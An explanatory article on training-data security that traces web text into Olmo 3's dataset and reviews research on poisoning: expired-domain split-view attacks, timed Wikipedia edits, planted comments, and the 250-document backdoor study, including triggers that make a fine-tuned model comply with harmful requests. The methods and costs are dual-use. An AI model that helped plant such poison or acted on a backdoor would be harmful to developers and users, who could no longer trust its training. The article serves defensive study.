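# Protecting the very large datasets used in machine learning: leaks, tampering and loss of control

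## How training data reach a model, and what protecting them means

In machine learning, a program called a model adjusts itself to fit a large number of examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The examples are its training data, and the organisation that trains it is its developer. For a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, most of the examples are text from the web, such as news articles, forum posts, manuals, recipes and computer code. Many people have some claim on that text, and few ever deal with the developer.

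Private text can leak from a training dataset or from the finished model. Strangers can tamper with the data. The people who wrote the text, or whom it describes, lose much of their say over what happens to it. For most of these problems, someone has proposed a simple rule, such as encrypting the stored data or deleting a record on request. How well such a rule can work depends a good deal on how the data reach the model.

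### The route of one web page

Suppose that in 2023 a member of a running club writes up a race for the club's website and names another runner who collapsed with a heart problem at mile ten. The page is imaginary, but it follows the route that real web pages took into the training data of Olmo 3, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, published together with its data.

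Few models allow this kind of tracing. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases. In 27 of them, the developer had published the finished model but little of what went into it. Among these, 23 met the audit's standard for stating the size of the dataset, five for explaining how the developer acquired the data, and none for breaking the data down by subject. Some gave partial information that fell short of the standard. Provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed them, is mostly not public.

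**Collection.** The club's hosting company serves the page to anyone who requests it. One program that requests it regularly is run by Common Crawl, a non-profit that downloads a large sample of the web about once a month and gives it away. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), a single crawl of seventeen days collected 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts. The number of hosts gives a rough idea of how many separate parties supply the raw material.

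**Storage.** Common Crawl keeps its archive of web pages on Amazon's storage service and has begun putting parts of it on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Anyone can download a copy. If a website later takes a page down, the copies remain.

**Filtering.** *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) started from 104 of these crawls, which ran up to the end of 2024 and contained 252.6 billion documents. For some crawls, it used plain text that an earlier research project, DCLM, had extracted from the pages. Software then discarded pages that came from blocklisted sites, were too short or too long, were heavy with symbols or repetition, or were not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, most of them duplicates, because crawlers revisit sites and sites copy one another. Removing exact copies reduced the total to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies (keeping the most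 recently crawled version) reduced it to 9.8 billion. A last pass cut out repeated passages such as page footers and left 9.7 billion documents, about one in 26 of the original. A race report in ordinary prose has a fair chance of passing these filters, but a bare table of finishing times would probably be discarded because it has too few letters.

A small classifier then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and scored each page for quality. It had learned to judge quality from examples, with chat logs and plain-language explanations as good text and a sample of ordinary web pages as bad. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the top 5% of pages appear seven times in the training mix and the bottom 40% are left out. People chose the thresholds, but nobody looked at the running club's page and decided to include it.

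**Pretraining** is the first and longest stage of training. It uses very large general data, and it is when the page affects the model. Pretraining for Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (fragments of text), most of them from web pages. Training the larger version of the model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, including two shorter stages on more selective data.

**Fine-tuning** is later training on smaller, chosen datasets, which shapes how the model behaves. Ettinger and colleagues used sample questions with good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then problems for which a program could score the model's attempts. Other models generated some of the examples. Other fine-tuning can involve a lot of human labelling, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that different developers sometimes handle different stages. A company that fine-tunes another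 developer's model therefore inherits the effects of training data it has never held.

**Use.** Anyone can download Olmo 3 and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the model on its own machines, and customers send it questions. Either way, a stranger can now type in the runner's name and read the model's response.

### How much text this is

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The dataset behind VaultGemma, a small Google language model, held 13 trillion tokens, or about 9.75 trillion words by that rule, as Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma*. If ten thousand people each read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, with no days off, they would need about 22 years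 to read it all.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) estimate in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that a book has about 100,000 words and that around 100 million books exist. By that estimate, VaultGemma's source dataset was about as long as all existing books combined. A dataset of that size is no longer especially large. DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that it trained its bigger model on 33 trillion tokens, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 each year.

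El-Mhamdi and colleagues think developers can't limit training data to vetted text without giving up a lot of performance. English Wikipedia held only about 4 billion words when they counted, whereas a billion people typing 300 words a day would produce about 10<sup>15</sup> words in a decade, roughly 250,000 times as many. They cite the training mix of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, which was 50% social media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books and 4% Wikipedia, so most of it was unverified writing by strangers.

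### How a model learns from examples

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed series of arithmetic steps that use them to turn an input into an output. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi (2026) gives 2.8 trillion for its open model K3. The parameters start out more or less random, and training adjusts them.

During pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then computes a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose the passage is "the runner crossed the finish" and the next token is "line". If the model gives "line" a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. At 25% the loss is 1.39, and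 at 100% it is zero.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues write this down in a standard form. Let θ be the list of parameters, *y* the context, *z* the token that followed it in the data, and *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) the model's prediction. Leaving aside a correction term that many developers add, training looks for parameters that make the total loss over all the examples small:

Loss(θ) = Σ ℓ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*), *z*)

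To find them, the software computes the gradient. This is a second list of numbers, as long as the first, giving for each parameter how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. An update then moves every parameter a small step the other way:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − η*g*

Here *g* is the gradient averaged over a batch of examples, and η sets the size of the step. The software repeats this with fresh batches, often hundreds of thousands of times. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of update, though the loss may depend on a score for a whole answer instead of the prediction of the next token.

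Two features of this procedure matter for protection. First, the race report makes tiny changes spread over the parameters, and billions of other documents add their own changes, so the model doesn't contain the report as a file that someone could later find and remove. Second, each example is a term in a sum that takes no account of who wrote it or why, so anyone who gets a page into the dataset has an influence, normally a minute one, on the finished model.

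In data poisoning, someone adds or alters training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. One possible result is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can behave normally in every test that does not include the trigger.

Leaks from the model itself depend on memorisation, which means that the parameters store particular training examples as well as general patterns. Extraction means getting the model to output such examples word for word or nearly so. Sinha and colleagues tested for this by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it continued with the next 50.

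### Secrecy, integrity and control over use

Government guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its American, British and New Zealand counterparts defines data security as protection from "unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction". That definition contains three aims. Secrecy means that nobody learns the data without authorization. Integrity means that nobody tampers with the data, either by altering existing data or by planting new data. Control over use means that those with a claim on the data decide what others may do with them.

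A measure that protects one of secrecy, integrity and control may do nothing for another. Encryption and access controls keep outsiders from reading a dataset, but Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, finds that they do not adequately address poisoning, which requires some way of filtering the data. With web text, for example, a developer collects a poisoned page in the same crawl as all the others and then encrypts it along with them. Control can fail even when secrecy and integrity are intact. A hospital might train a model on patient records that no outsider has seen or altered, but for a purpose the patients never agreed to.

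It can also be unclear whose control is at stake. A data owner, meaning anyone with a claim over how data are used, can be the author, the person described or the organisation that holds the data, and permission from one does not remove the claims of the others. For the race report, these are the club member who wrote it, the runner who collapsed, and the club. The author may be glad of readers but object to a company training a commercial model on the text. The runner, who did not write the report and cannot edit the website, may want the sentence about the heart problem removed everywhere. The club might happily license the whole site.

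### What a simple formula would be

A formula for protection would be a rule that a program can check mechanically and that guarantees one of the three aims whatever an adversary does. "Use only reputable sources" is not mechanical, because someone has to judge which sources are reputable. A program can apply the rule "Discard any page that contains a phrase from this list of known spam", but an adversary can avoid the phrases. A cryptographic hash comes much closer to meeting both conditions. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes. A program that recomputes it can therefore detect any alteration made after the fingerprint was taken, but the hash gives no information about what happened to the file before then.

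Personal information shows how hard the first half can be. When Ettinger and colleagues prepared a collection of academic PDFs for Olmo 3, they wanted to remove documents that exposed private details about individuals. They found that a list of forbidden details would not work, because a conference paper gives its authors' names and employers, and so might a bank statement, which does not belong in training data. They instead considered whether each document was of a type meant for the public. One language model looked for sensitive details on the first page, and a smaller one identified the document type from the first 5,000 characters. The procedure removed 4.9% of the collection. It runs automatically, but it relies on judgements that can be wrong.

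The integrity of training data is harder to check than that of a bank ledger, where every entry has a correct value. If an entry says that Ann paid Ben £40 on Tuesday, an auditor can compare it with the receipt and the other bank's copy, and can check whether the totals balance. Tampering makes an entry wrong, so the auditor can find it by looking for wrong entries.

Most web text has no defined true value. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of people finishing the sentences "vaccines are" or "Republicans are". Honest people would finish them differently however much text each of them supplied, so an auditor has no true next word to compare the data against. A page planted by a propagandist can be identical to one that a sincere believer wrote.

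Some training data can be judged correct or incorrect. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that people usually agree on how to label a single image, and some of the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 consist of mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program can verify. The web also contains many false statements. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, and a false sentence may belong where it is, as in a novel or an article that quotes a rumour to refute it. A formula for pretraining text would therefore have to rest on something other than the correctness of the content, such as whether the bits have changed since a certain date or how far a single document can move the parameters.

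## Web datasets altered before or after collection, and what file checks prevent

Checking that a file has not changed is about the easiest protection to automate. A program can check a billion files without interpreting their contents, using methods based on decades of cryptography research. The main limit is that a hash detects only changes made after someone computed it.

### How a cryptographic hash works

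Most datasets that offer fingerprints use a hash function called SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The function cuts the file into blocks of 64 bytes and keeps a running state of 256 bits. It mixes each block in turn into the state through 64 rounds of shifting, adding and combining bits. The state after the last block is the hash. A small difference anywhere in the file soon spreads through the whole state. For example, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

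There are more possible files than hashes, so different files with the same hash must exist. The protection depends on nobody knowing how to find them. An attacker who wants to replace a particular photograph with another that has the same SHA-256 hash can do little better than try files at random, which would take about 2<sup>256</sup> tries, a number with 78 digits. An attacker who gets to make both files needs only about 2<sup>128</sup> tries, but at a billion billion tries per second that would still take some ten trillion years. Researchers have made pairs of different files that share a hash under two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1. An engineer preparing a new version of Wikipedia's downloadable copies therefore suggested replacing both with SHA-256. The suggestion appears in *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator,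 the public task tracker of the foundation that runs Wikipedia.

A match is only useful if the hash comes from a safe place, since an attacker who can edit the list of hashes can swap in the altered file's hash. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint government guidance document, recommends that dataset publishers also sign their data digitally, which ties it to the holder of a secret key.

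### Datasets published as lists of addresses

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of image files. LAION-400M, a 2021 dataset for training models on pictures and captions together, lists about 408 million addresses, each with a caption. Anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from the original websites, which span some 5.6 million domains. Distributing the pictures themselves would raise copyright and privacy problems and take a lot of disk space. The pictures listed in a later dataset, LAION-5B, take up several hundred terabytes. The maintainers therefore see the pictures in one year and a developer downloads them in another, from websites that neither controls.

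Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out what an attacker could do between the time a dataset's maintainer lists an image's address and the time a developer downloads the image. A domain's holder pays a regular fee to keep it. If the holder stops paying, the name goes back on sale, and its buyer controls what every address under it returns. If a running club let its domain lapse, and LAION-400M listed a photo from the club's race report, the new owner could serve any picture under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different things at the same address.

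They checked every domain in ten such datasets in May and August 2022. The share of pictures on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in the English part of LAION-5B to 6.48% in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. Older lists generally had a larger share, but new lists can contain expired domains too. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker with $1,000 could have bought. Compiling it had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the first websites to disappear.

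Carlini and colleagues estimated that, at July 2023 domain prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 pictures.

Far fewer pictures than that are enough to do damage. On their own machines, the researchers trained an image model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had swapped 1,000 pictures for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They left the captions unchanged because someone who buys a domain cannot alter them. They tried to make the model give a chosen picture a particular wrong label, which worked for 60% of the targets. They also tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless picture as unsafe, which worked for 90%.

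The risk depends largely on whether people are still downloading these datasets. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests for twelve months, starting in August 2022. They answered requests for pictures with "not found", so they poisoned nothing. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from crawlers that had nothing to do with the datasets. The researchers counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the listed pictures they controlled, including some from each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for such pictures. By this strict count, they report more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

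They also searched for domains that had changed owners and begun serving different pictures since the dataset came out, which could mean that someone had already done it. In Conceptual Captions 3M, a Google dataset from 2018, they found one such domain by comparing pictures for visual similarity. It belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered pictures, and found nothing malicious.

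This is decent evidence that nobody had bought up domains to poison either dataset by August 2022. It doesn't rule out attackers who broke into a website without buying it, or whose replacement pictures closely resembled the originals. It also doesn't cover the years since, in which organised projects such as Poison Fountain, which *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines, have begun to serve corrupted text to crawlers.

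Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it exposes no flaw in the checks themselves. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. They compared their attack to SQL injection, a way of breaking into databases that has a well-known fix but remains a concern because people don't always apply it. Both points are reasonable, though the dataset makers had a better reason to omit the check than most programmers who carelessly leave databases open to SQL injection.

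### What an exact match costs

Hashing fully protects against split-view poisoning, even if the domain has changed owners since collection. The maintainer publishes a SHA-256 hash for each picture when it is collected. The developer's download program recomputes the hash and discards any picture that doesn't match.

Hash checks also reject pictures that websites have altered for ordinary reasons. Websites routinely recompress, resize or crop pictures, or upload sharper versions, and each of these changes the hash completely. Carlini and colleagues still had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, so they could measure the loss. Of 3.3 million pictures from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A developer who required a match would have kept a third of the dataset and discarded 1.8 million pictures that were still online, nearly all of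 them presumably harmless.

Nobody had kept the original files for LAION-400M, but a numerical summary of each picture, computed by a model called CLIP, was still available. The researchers compared these with summaries of the downloaded pictures and counted a picture as changed if the similarity fell below 0.99 (identical summaries score 1). By that measure, 175 million pictures had changed in a download from April 2022 and 183 million in one from August. The count hardly rose between the two downloads, so some of the apparent changes may come from how the researchers' own software handled the pictures. Whatever the cause, this test would have rejected more than 40% of the dataset, even though it is much looser than a cryptographic hash.

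An even looser check could use a perceptual hash, a fingerprint designed to give similar pictures similar codes, so that a resized photo would pass. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes. But a check that tolerates harmless changes must also accept many different pictures for each entry, and an attacker can search among those for one that does harm. Such pictures also exist for SHA-256, but no one can find them, whereas several research groups have built pictures that fool perceptual hashes. Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to a perceptual hash would keep more of the data without meaningfully preventing the attack.

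Developers and maintainers have mostly chosen to keep the data rather than require hash checks. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets (Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But using that option is voluntary, and the hashes for LAION-400M are optional too. The researchers' explanation is that "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

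Only some newer datasets include hashes. Multimodal C4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC all appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper was public, and none of them included hashes. *DataComp* (2023), which collected billions of captioned images from Common Crawl, published a SHA-256 hash for each one and credited Carlini and colleagues with the idea. The NSA's guidance has since made the same recommendation that curators attach a hash to every item they list and downloaders discard whatever fails the check. Datasets that contain the text itself, such as the one for Olmo 3, don't have this weakness, because a developer who downloads them never goes back to the original websites.

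### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

A dataset that includes its own text can still contain text that someone altered just before collection. Wikipedia, the clearest example, forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete copies, known as dumps or snapshots, which many developers train on. Anyone can edit an article, and although volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, any that is present when the article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Developers can use a hash of the snapshot to confirm that their download matches it, but this check doesn't detect vandalism that was copied into the snapshot before the hash was computed.

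A bad edit is more likely to end up in a Wikipedia snapshot if the attacker can predict when the snapshot program will reach the article. At the time of the study, Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. The English snapshot took nearly a day, and the program worked through the articles in a regular order at a regular pace. Using public records, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when the program would reach a given article to within about half an hour. They also checked 18 months of edit history to see how long bad edits last, and about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. They did not change any articles themselves.

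Carlini and colleagues combined the two and estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would have ended up in the snapshot if the attacker tried once per article at the best moment. Where the copying time was uncertain, they made assumptions that lower the estimate, counting an edit as too late if it came after the earliest possible time and giving volunteers until the latest possible time to undo it. However, they left out the blocks and rate limits that would stop anyone from vandalising millions of articles in a day, so the figure is best read as the chance that a single edit ends up in the snapshot. The NSA's guidance repeats it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, though Carlini and colleagues think poisoning that much is unlikely in practice.

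Smaller Wikipedias tend to be easier targets. Of 35 other language editions, 22 had a higher estimated rate than English, and the highest was 25.3%. Their snapshots take less time and change less from one to the next, so the timing is easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia for those languages because less other text is available.

Changing how Wikipedia times its snapshots can limit tampering that hashing can't prevent. Wikipedia could copy articles in a random order, which would force an attacker to keep the bad text up for the whole run. Carlini and colleagues calculate that this would protect about 90% of articles if a run takes 24 hours and vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. This would remove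 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Neither measure would stop an edit that looks fine to a human reader and that nobody reverses.

Wikimedia has since reorganised its snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. Since January 2026 it has made them only once a month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). A new system has replaced some of the old files, but the old system still produces the popular file that contains just the articles. Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer chances, but they still follow a schedule, and it is unclear whether the order of copying remains as predictable as it was.

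The new system publishes SHA-256 hashes and computes them only after a wiki's export has succeeded, so the presence of the hash file also shows that the export is complete. But if the export included vandalized text, the file will still match its hash.

Hashes also depend on the software that produces them. In September 2025 the user OloffTheMeta (2025), in *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size*, reported a fault in the main English Wikipedia download, and another user noticed that its hash files were far too small. The job that joins the pieces of the download had run four times, and an engineer suspected that each restart had added another copy to a leftover file. The fault was accidental, but it left anyone who relied on the official hashes that month without reliable ones to check their download against.

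### Comments planted on ordinary web pages

Most pretraining text comes from general crawls of the web, which are harder to protect. According to the NSA's guidance, crawled data have no original, curated version to hash. There are also no editors to undo bad changes, and no limit on how much a legitimate page may change between visits. The earliest hash anyone can compute is of the page as the crawler found it.

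An attacker can add text to a web page without owning it, because many websites let strangers post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training dataset, without posting anything on real websites. They took saved pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive, replaced the existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through text extraction and filters like those for Olmo 3. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the shares that remain after each of three stages: the page has comments, the planted comment survives conversion to plain text, and the page passes the filters.

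0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So about 0.13% of attempts succeed. In a separate experiment on backdoors, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would need about 250 / 0.00134 attempts, which is roughly 190,000. The last stage consists of three filters in a row, and the losses look like this:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left (rounded) |
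|---|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | | 186,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,300 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,500 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 530 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Nearly all the attempts fail immediately because there is nowhere to comment. The attacker would post closer to 6,300 comments, which is not many for an automated program.

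The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker, though. It counts every page with comments as one where a stranger can post. In a larger count of about 373,000 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,000, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If the attacker used only those, and they survived the later stages at the same rate, the number of attempts would rise to a little over 800,000. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they also can't tell from the saved pages which sites run spam filters. They inserted comments into pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so they assume that the crawler returns after a comment is posted. None of this makes the attack infeasible. Their own range for 250 documents, which allows for a lower success rate, is 100,000 to a million pages.

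Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of documents would be about twice Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 dataset, which is 0.067%. But someone would have to try every one of the billions of pages in Common Crawl to reach 0.13%, so the rate is more informative as a chance per attempt.

The planted text made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. With their natural comments, 7.2% of pages passed, compared with 5.5% with planted ones. The filters evaluate a whole page at a time, and a 37-word comment is a small part of most pages. The researchers also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but survival did not improve significantly, probably for the same reason.

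Buying advertisements did not prove a workable way to insert text into web datasets, although an advertiser can pay to put text on thousands of other people's pages. Common Crawl saves each page as the server first sends it, before a browser would fetch any advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots in its archive, 93% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements sat in sealed frames whose contents the surrounding page can't read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but it consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray bits of code. Advertising networks seal these frames for other reasons, so the protection is incidental.

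To stop planted comments, developers could strip comments out before training, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare successive crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments with suspicion. All of these need information about who wrote which part of a page, which a hash doesn't contain. Stripping comments would also remove the content of forums, which developers want. The NSA's guidance suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. That works against an attacker who controls one site, but a program that posts the same claim on thousands of sites would pass the check.

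### What survives rewriting and fine-tuning

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text that has already passed the filters. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish on cue, survived in 1.2% of documents. In examples that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the harmful content survived 70% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore works quite well against backdoors that depend on an exact string but poorly against propaganda in ordinary English, because nothing in it looks like an error.

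The researchers then trained small models to see whether such claims have any effect. They used three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and planted short questions and answers that favoured the first of each. They tested each model on new sentences of the same kind, recording how often it gave a higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's choice. Without poisoning, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so 52.5% of the time, close to chance. When planted text made up 0.001% of its training tokens, the figure was 63.7%, and at 0.1% it was 71.5%.

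Fine-tuning each model on ordinary chat and safety examples, which contained no planted text, then removed most of the effect. Afterwards the largest model favoured the attacker's choice only 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points more often than an unpoisoned model given the same fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift at the highest dose, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Large commercial models would keep very little if that trend continued, but this is a long extrapolation, because they can have a thousand times as many parameters as the largest model tested and developers fine-tune them on different data.

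The doses were also large compared with what the comment attack would deliver. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so the smallest dose tested, 0.001% of the data, was about 520,000 tokens. That equals some 10,000 comments of the length that Graf and colleagues planted. The 250 comments in the earlier calculation would come to about 12,500 tokens, around a fortieth of that dose. At a success rate of 0.13%, placing 10,000 comments would take about eight million attempts. If the share of the data determines the effect, an equivalent attack on a dataset the size of Olmo 3's would take hundreds of millions of attempts, which is beyond any plausible commenting campaign.

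## The 250-document experiment, and whether a small share of bad data is safe

The estimate that a commenting campaign would take hundreds of millions of attempts is based on the assumption that the effect of planted text depends on its share of the dataset. If that is true, an attacker needs ten times as much planted text for the same effect when the dataset has ten times as much clean text. A developer could then tolerate bad data below a certain percentage. The largest datasets would be the safest, because few attackers could produce enough text to reach that percentage.

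Until 2025, most research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, set that share at 0.1%. Developers generally train larger models on more text, so a fixed share means more poisoned text for larger models. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla scaling, is about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 0.1% of the data for a model with 13 billion parameters would be 260 million tokens. For the 33 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek's bigger model, it would be 33 billion, about six times the length of English Wikipedia.

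In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that a small share of bad data is safe and found that it fails for a simple kind of backdoor. At every model size they tried, 250 planted documents were enough to create the backdoor, although the largest models were trained on almost 22 times as much clean text as the smallest.

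### Seventy-two models and one trigger

The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on the standard amount of text, 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the dataset at random positions, which made 12 combinations of model size and document count. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, for another 12 combinations. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

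Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

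Their measure was perplexity, which comes from the loss that a model minimises in training. For a text of *n* tokens, where the model gave the *i*-th token a probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, it is the exponential of the average loss:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

If every token had a probability of 25%, as in a guess among four equally likely tokens, the average loss would be 1.39 and the perplexity 4. Normal output from the trained models had a perplexity below about 50, and gibberish reached several hundred. The researchers took 300 excerpts of clean text, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because a rise that large meant the text was noticeably degraded.

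The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table gives that total as a share of each model's standard dataset. The rises in perplexity are approximate because they were read from charts in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Planted share | Rise in perplexity by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
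| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the highest share of bad data but the smallest rise in the table, the opposite of what would be expected if the share decided the outcome. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart, with final rises of roughly 355 to 460.

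With 100 planted documents, the attack failed at every model size. In the successful runs, the gibberish usually appeared after the model had trained on between 100 and 250 of them. The threshold for this backdoor is probably in that range, but the study didn't test any totals within it.

The share probably mattered so little because clean documents hardly affect what the model learns about the trigger. If the trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the dataset, every update that involves it comes from a planted document, however many clean documents there are. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might offset any dilution. The runs on half and double the standard data suggest that dilution is weak even when model size is fixed, since the attack succeeded with about the same number of planted documents even though the amount of clean text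 varied fourfold.

### Later clean training, and poisoned fine-tuning

Training from scratch is expensive, so the researchers tested a second backdoor by resuming the training of Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. Its trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the planted share between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many planted documents the model had trained on. Each planted document was less effective when many were in the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and the same number of planted documents contributes to fewer updates when they are packed into fewer batches.

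They then continued training on only clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack, which had worked nearly every time, slowly became less reliable. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the planted documents, but they compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest. The test was also short, since a full run is about 142,000 steps and 1,700 is little more than 1% of that.

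For fine-tuning, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that normally refuses harmful requests. Each planted example paired a harmful request and a trigger with a compliant answer. For each one, the dataset also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The attack's success again depended largely on the number of planted examples, and increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

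### What 250 documents means for a real dataset

The figure of 250 applies to a narrow case. Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours with low stakes, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant vulnerable code or to bypass safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data. Souly and colleagues also did not check whether the backdoors they planted in pretraining would survive a commercial model's fine-tuning.

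Today's largest models are also far outside the tested range. Kimi's K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. In a dataset of 33 trillion tokens, 420,000 planted tokens would be about 0.0000013%, less than a hundredth of the smallest share tested. The flat trend across a 22-fold range of model sizes is a good reason not to count on dilution, but it doesn't establish what happens in models this much larger.

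The attacker still has to get the documents into the dataset. Souly and colleagues added theirs directly, so no filter could remove them. Anthropic considers access the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned page was included could always make that page longer. It argues that the finding therefore helps defenders more than attackers.

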